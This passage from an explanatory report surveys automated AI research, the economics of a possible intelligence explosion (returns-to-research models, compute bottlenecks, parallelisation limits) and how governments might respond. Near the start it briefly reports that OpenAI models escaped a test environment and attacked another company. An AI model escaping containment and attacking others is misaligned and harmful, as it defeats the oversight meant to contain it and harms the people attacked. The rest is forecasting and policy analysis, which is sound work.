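# Automated AI research and a fast transition to superintelligence: could governments respond in time, and how?

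## What automated AI research is and why its speed matters for government

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers: choosing, coding, running and judging the experiments that make AI better. In 2023 the best systems could handle only research tasks that take a person seconds. They now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review by authors at universities, policy institutes and AI companies. As AI systems take over more of this work, each improvement in AI helps produce the next one faster. Years of progress might then happen in months, while laws and treaties usually take years.

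The idea is old, but it entered mainstream politics only in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists that incident, evidence of misuse and a growing number of warnings from scientists among the main reasons a once-abstract debate reached the public. By mid-September the heads of three competing companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had all called for slower development.

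### How companies build and improve a frontier model

A frontier company trains the most capable AI models of its time. It makes a model by running a learning program over a large body of data on many thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model predicts the data well. This training run can last three months or more. The company then trains the model further on narrower goals. In mathematics and coding, for instance, the model attempts problems and learns from whether its attempts succeed.

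How capable an AI model is depends on data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power a company has for training models, running them and testing research ideas. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of compute. Researchers find them mostly by running experiments, which also use compute.

Effective compute combines two of these inputs by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, the same chips would provide roughly six times as much effective compute after a year, and a company that also doubled its chips would have about thirteen times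 as much. The two factors are hard to separate, however. The transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute, so some of what looks like progress in algorithms may have depended on companies buying more chips.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone has to watch for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

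AI systems now take part in all of this, though more in some parts than others, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the clearest account of how people and AI divide the work. In engineering, Anthropic's model Claude can work out how to solve a vaguely stated problem. In research, it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else has specified. It is much weaker at choosing goals, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

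An Anthropic experiment shows how much of a research project AI agents could do on their own in the spring of 2026. The company gave a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that act on their own) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

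Anthropic has a commercial interest in such results, which it published days after filing confidentially to go public. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes critics who doubt that the company sincerely wants to slow down. They question Anthropic's motives more than the experiment, whose limits Anthropic itself states, but their doubts are still a good reason to want measurements from people outside the companies.

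### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nonetheless favoured building it early and thought that human survival depended on doing so.

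Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each later step takes half as long as the one before, any number of steps fits into two years, until physical limits intervene. If each step takes twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, four steps take fifteen years and the fifth takes another sixteen. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, and most of the current disagreement about speed is over which is closer to the truth.

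The modern version of the argument requires only large numbers of models that are good at AI research, whereas Good's required one machine that outdoes everybody at everything. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems.

Training a model is expensive, but once it exists a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, or one human working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way,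 the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the frontier companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that the models match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, but a million researchers sharing one set of chips for their experiments would spend much of their time waiting.

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers in a similar loop, but people still did most of the work in each round, so their pace limited progress. AI systems might instead replace people on a growing share of the tasks, so that each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process than the last one did.

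Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones, with little human work. Some writers reserve the term for full automation. Anthropic, for example, uses it to mean a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In June 2026, the company wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so.

### Automation, acceleration and superintelligence

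The automation of research tasks, faster AI progress and superintelligence are distinct, and any of them could happen without the other two. People who discuss this subject often confuse them.

Automation may bring only modest acceleration. Suppose that coding takes up half the time of a research project and that AI makes coding ten times faster. The project would still take 55% as long as before, and even instant coding would only double its pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers, with Claude's help, began to produce code faster than human reviewers could check it.

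Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after that as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of training by trial and reward. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Such systems are very unlikely to have done enough research to cause the acceleration, so faster growth in AI capabilities is weak evidence that the feedback loop has started.

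Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a period in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Either could happen without the other, since human researchers might reach superintelligence slowly, over decades, and an explosion could hit limits before producing it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet turned their definition into a precise measurement, which will matter to any government that wants to write a law that takes effect when an explosion begins. They also note that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

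In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has an official meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so a federal notice about Super Intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI developers typically still use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

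### Why speed is a separate problem from danger

The speed of AI progress determines how long people have to prepare for the harm AI could do. Suppose a model that can help an amateur design viruses arrives ten years after the first warning signs. In that time, a government can build vaccine plants, write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, find out which rules fail and correct them. If the same model arrives after one year, the government may only have time to issue an emergency order.

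The important comparison is between how fast the threat grows and how fast the defence does. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the same example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Computer security is more hopeful because attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although organisations may still be slow to install the fixes.

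Government mostly moves slowly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that understanding a new technology's effects and working out a response already takes years, and workers may lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. Greater intelligence does not remove every delay. Anthropic gives the examples of a drug's long-term effects, which take decades of use to observe, and elections, whose dates are set by a constitution. Suppose that a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement. If AI progresses at a steady pace, the law will apply to models three years more advanced than the ones its drafters knew. If progress were ten times faster, those models would be as advanced as thirty years of progress at the original pace would have made them.

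A burst of progress would leave less time to deal with every other problem AI poses, including unemployment, surveillance by authoritarian states and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks are emerging. A government acting in haste might also pass restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

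Faster progress would also bring medical cures forward, so delay would mean more deaths. AI might speed up safety research, forecasting and routine government work. Even a superhuman system might not transform the world quickly, since scientific experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. These points make the problem smaller, but companies use new models internally before releasing them, so much of AI research could still be automated before anyone outside knew. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. How much governments should spend on preparation, and how much delay to AI progress they should accept, depends on how likely a very fast transition is.

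### Two questions and four answers

Governments therefore face two questions: how fast the transition from today's AI to superintelligence could be, and what they could do about it in the time available.

There are four main views on the second question. Supporters of prohibition want a legal ban on building superintelligence or self-improving AI, either open-ended or until developers meet stated conditions, and some would begin with a pause, a temporary halt to some or all frontier development. Supporters of pacing would let development continue within agreed limits on its rate or level. Supporters of licensing and supervision would require companies to get official permission before training, using or releasing certain models, and would have outsiders check their conduct. Supporters of preparation would leave the speed of development alone and focus on defences, emergency plans and quicker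 institutions. These views overlap in practice. For example, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting by AI companies, tools for pacing automated research, and emergency plans.

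## The case that AI research could compress years of progress into months

People who expect a very fast transition argue mainly that the research workforce would grow from thousands of people to millions of AI copies once companies automate AI research. Tom Davidson, working with Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden, set out much of this argument in 2025 in papers for Forethought.

Chan and colleagues reviewed this case in September 2026. Davidson and Eth are among the co-authors, so the review is not an independent check on Forethought's work. But the others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's models. The co-authors claim that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence so far, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed.

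### From thousands of researchers to millions

Comparing AI systems with today's whole research staff may understate how much they would add. Davidson told Transformer that only "double digits" of top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations. If AI systems reached the level of those researchers, it would be like going from one family working on AI to a city the size of New York.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if everybody worked at a tenth of the speed, so a large increase in either should speed it up. This argument is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size, since the millionth researcher may add far less than the hundredth.

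The automated workforce would also keep growing. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, and software for a substantial share. If prices keep falling at that pace, Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

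AI research will probably be among the first kinds of work that companies automate. It happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and a company that automates it gains an advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that take a human expert several months.

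In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He based the estimate on public information and said he had reached it reluctantly. It is a personal judgement, and he works at a company that hopes to build such systems.

### A model of the feedback loop

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The standard way to weigh these two effects comes from the economics of innovation.

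Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The simplest version of the model has two assumptions:

- S = R^r, so that r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles.
- AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort they supply each month is proportional to S.

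For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce supplying that effort is now twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

When r is 1, the second doubling takes twice as much effort as the first, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so progress continues at a steady pace. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and each doubling is quicker than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback loop weakens, even though AI systems are still doing all the work.

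Suppose that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% as long | 10 months | 4 days |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 19 months | 1 month |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 3 months |
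| 0.7 | 135% as long | 160 months | 3.6 years |

With r at 2, then, the whole gain arrives within a year, and with r at 0.7 it takes more than thirteen years.

The model ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments and sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that economists built it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but in practice they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

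### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated AI research, because no company has fully automated it. Researchers instead estimate r from the history of human research, comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

The best data come from the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each accepted one adds to playing strength. Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted the gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just below the threshold and not clearly different from it.

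Epoch also estimated r for computer vision, for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for two kinds of software that solve mathematical problems. For each field it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing, so each estimate rests on a single data point. All four medians were above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch gave more weight to chess and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

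Ho and Whitfill later used counts of published papers to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. For the other two fields, it runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before if r were 0.38, and about 60% as long if r were 3.21.

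The intervals cover statistical uncertainty but not the weakness of the data. Papers on language models leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the computer vision work that one technique in the transformer drew on heavily. Ho and Whitfill think that counting academic research properly might raise r, since academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which suggests a higher r.

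Other errors could make estimates of r too high. Some past gains in software may have depended on the growing supply of chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022 instead, and their figures imply an r slightly under 1.

AI research also needs compute for experiments. Under one common assumption about how far researchers can replace compute, Ho and Whitfill's estimates all fall by two thirds, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested two versions of a model of this trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got conflicting answers.

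Values of r above and below 1 are therefore both plausible. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of old data will not settle whether r is above 1. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and recording how many useful improvements each finds. If budget had only a small effect, that would suggest the loop could run on existing chips.

### How much progress could fit into a year

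Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become. They assume that training efficiency now doubles every four and a half months and that AI systems take over all the research. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today, so a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

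This result also depends on a separate parameter for how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at any one moment. Chan and colleagues set it at 1.4, the average for Ho and Whitfill's three fields. Twice as many researchers would then make about 2.6 times as much progress, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a reason why extra researchers contribute less. If twice as many researchers made only twice as much progress, as in the simple model above, the same r of about 1.4 would give a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months. That is still very fast by the standards of legislation, but the exact timing depends heavily on this second parameter, which nobody knows well.

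To account for more of the uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, varying r, the initial jump in speed when AI systems take over the research, and how far software can improve. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, with better chips and better software combined, but in the forecast all of the progress comes from software.

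Effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), another Forethought paper. Three years at that rate is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, only the r = 2 case in the table above reaches that gain within a year. But if millions of new researchers cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table falls by two thirds, and ten doublings take about six months at r = 1.2 and ten months at r = 1. The size of the initial jump therefore matters as much as r, and the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for r.

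*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, reaches similar speeds without using a single r. It estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, lays out the main steps. In that account, companies are on course to build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can fully automate research engineering. From there, people without AI help might need about five years to build an AI that can do all of AI research. If superhuman coders made research ten times faster, those five years would shrink to six months, and the next milestone would come sooner still.

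This method lets experts argue about each step separately, but its inputs are judgements, and some of them have changed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a similar coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is still later than 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario.

### Training runs, data and tasks that resist automation

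Supporters also have answers to the other main objections, though less evidence for them. One objection is that training runs take months, and adding researchers doesn't remove the wait. Chan and colleagues reply that a company can keep improving the same model after its main run, and that more efficient training reaches a given level of capability sooner. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

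*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that, however large the improvements become, progress can approach infinite speed within a finite time only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks towards zero. But governments could face a serious problem long before that. If a new generation arrived every three months and each was four times as efficient as the last, software would improve 256-fold in a year, which would take three years at today's rate.

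Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can get round this where they can check their own attempts. AI research is unusually well suited to that because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. Davidson told Transformer that the most useful data would be examples of how people do AI research, which the companies produce themselves.

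Some tasks may take longer to automate than others and slow the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) addresses this problem with a mathematical model of several linked fields of research. Progress in one field raises productivity in the others, and the extra economic output pays for more research. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that fast enough automation of both software and chip research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The model identifies the conditions for this, but nobody has data on which tasks will prove hard or how much they would slow the rest.

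### What would end the process

When r is above 1, the doubling times in the model add up to a finite total. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over ten months, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because any given computation needs some minimum amount of hardware and energy.

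The distance to that limit affects the explosion's size more than its duration. At r = 2, the first ten doublings take ten months and the next ten take about nine days. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the process would stop after the first ten doublings, whereas a millionfold improvement would take only about nine days longer.

Davidson estimated the limit by interviewing people about how far AI might exceed the efficiency of the human brain, then asking others to review the figures. In a discussion of the paper, he called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

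Rapid progress could continue after the software loop ends. By then AI systems might have improved chip design or the machines that make chips, and more hardware could keep the research going, though more slowly.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a separate argument that does not depend on the software loop. It covers research in general, not only AI research, and starts from trends that were already under way when people did nearly all the work.

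They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The difference hardly matters while AI contributes little to research. But once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow 13-fold in the following year, an increase that would take 65 years at the human rate.

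The trends may weaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity and other inputs to limit training runs after they grow roughly another 10,000-fold. They project that effective compute would grow about fivefold a year over the following decade, half the earlier rate or less. If AI research effort also grew fivefold a year, total research effort would triple in the first year after AI matched people. Human research effort alone would take 28 years to triple.

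Returns to research effort are much lower in the wider economy than in software. Epoch cites an estimate of r for the whole US economy of 0.32 and obtained 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Progress could still be rapid, because AI research effort would grow so fast. With 25-fold growth a year, even an r of 0.25 would mean that technology's effect on productivity more than doubles each year. This overstates the gain, because the US estimate counts spending on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, and AI would mostly multiply the researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest and drug development and particle physics held back by slow or expensive experiments.

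MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People would not think or negotiate ten times faster just because technology advanced faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to settle some questions in advance.

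### From faster research to superintelligence

Supporters argue in detail that fully automating AI research could make AI software improve much faster, but they mostly assume that this improvement would produce AI far better than people at nearly everything.

The gap begins with what S measures. If every gain went into running models with less compute, a company would end up with billions of AI researchers no more capable than the first million. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably change little. Chan and colleagues also consider gains in training efficiency, which let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. To include these gains in their equations, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in ability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It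 may even be too cautious, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

The best support for the missing step, from more effective compute to greater ability, comes from earlier models. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 17 to 20 doublings. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant little, whereas GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science, law and history. Ten doublings from software would be half that many or slightly more, so it is reasonable to expect a large rise in ability.

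It is less certain how far the gain would spread beyond AI research. GPT-4 became competent in many subjects at once partly because people had already written about all of them. No comparable body of writing exists for abilities that no human has. In mathematics and programming, a model can go beyond its human examples by checking its own answers, but Chan and colleagues recognise that advances in fields such as biology might have to rely on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

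## The case that bottlenecks will keep progress gradual

People who expect gradual progress mostly accept that AI systems will take over more of AI research. But they doubt that extra research labour would speed up progress much while chips, data and good judgement stay scarce. Nathan Lambert takes this position in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), arguing that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

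The case for gradual progress combines two claims. The first is that AI capabilities will grow slowly because of bottlenecks in the research process. The second is that society will absorb new capabilities slowly, however fast they arrive. The claims need separate evidence because a person can accept one without the other, and they lead to different advice for governments.

### Compute that labour cannot replace

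Automated researchers would have to share a company's existing chips for their experiments. How much that would slow them down depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists describe such trade-offs with the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = [a L^p + (1 − a) C^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour, C is compute and a is the weight on labour. Y, L and C are each set to 1 at today's levels. The parameter p describes how easily one input can replace the other. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas case, and more labour always speeds up research. When p is below 0, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps the pace of research.

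With p = −1 and a = 0.5, for example, the formula reduces to Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/C). If labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays at 1, Y is 2 / 1.001, or just under 2. The labour term has almost vanished by then, so a further million researchers would change nothing. The table gives the pace of research, as a multiple of today's, for other values of p:

| p | Labour up 10-fold | Labour up 1,000-fold | Labour up 1,000,000-fold | Ceiling |
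|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Estimates of p from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. One estimate for US manufacturing, which Epoch AI has used to argue against a software-only explosion, corresponds to p of about −0.4. Progress at a company that reached such a ceiling would then slow down, because its research effort would stop growing while each improvement became harder to find than the last.

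Progress can also slow down without hitting a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fell below 1 when they used the Cobb-Douglas case, with compute making up about two thirds of research spending.

### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace labour in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p), is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

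Whitfill and Wu first used raw compute and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

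The two versions disagree because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the raw-compute version, they seem to have switched to the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the other version, the input is an experiment near the size of the largest models, which grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies then appear to have spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

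Neither version is obviously right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the raw-compute version, but if that version described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer. The frontier version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant.

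The raw-compute result also depends on the data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The second figure is below the threshold, so there would be a bottleneck, but a mild one. With a = 0.5, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu also examined whether an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. If compute and labour are substitutes, it could when returns to research are high enough. If they are complements, an explosion requires software improvements to get easier to find as software advances, and in that case a constant human staff could eventually produce one too. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

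Both have since joined a larger group, whose paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose, as well as a cheaper test in which research managers are asked how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

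### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson thinks automated researchers would need less compute per discovery because they could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter. Davidson replies that the world can now run fewer of those than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but a much weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, since the research workforce grew over the same years.

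Past AI research gives less reason for optimism about small experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the algorithms for a model's main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping a company until it had more compute.

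Davidson's other main objection is to extrapolating so far from the data. Economists usually estimate p from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The data also come from adding workers, not from making them cleverer or faster. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to optimistic values of p, which nobody has tested over that range either.

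His own estimate of p, between −0.2 and 0, is based mainly on considering what unlimited talent could achieve. At p = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold, which he finds implausibly low after discussing the possibilities with AI researchers. Even so, he puts only a 10–40% chance on an explosion that raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

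### Research that cannot all happen at once

Besides sharing chips, a larger research workforce would have to divide up the work without duplicating it. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds a growth model around this difference. Some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish, and a million researchers can all contribute only if there are a million useful tasks to do at once. In the model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for dividing up the work and combining the results.

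If that technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual argument for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, and he notes that AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. But he argues that the historical data on returns to research can't be used to predict when it will happen. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

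### Tasks that still need people

Human labour could become the scarce input instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another. In the model, better AI does more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, though that share never reaches zero. If research needs every task in fixed proportions and people move to the tasks AI can't do, the same staff can support at most ten times as much research when 10% of the work still needs people, and at most a hundred times as much when 1% does. The speed of research then depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

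The best recent evidence on those tasks comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate agent for each paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional credits to run experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

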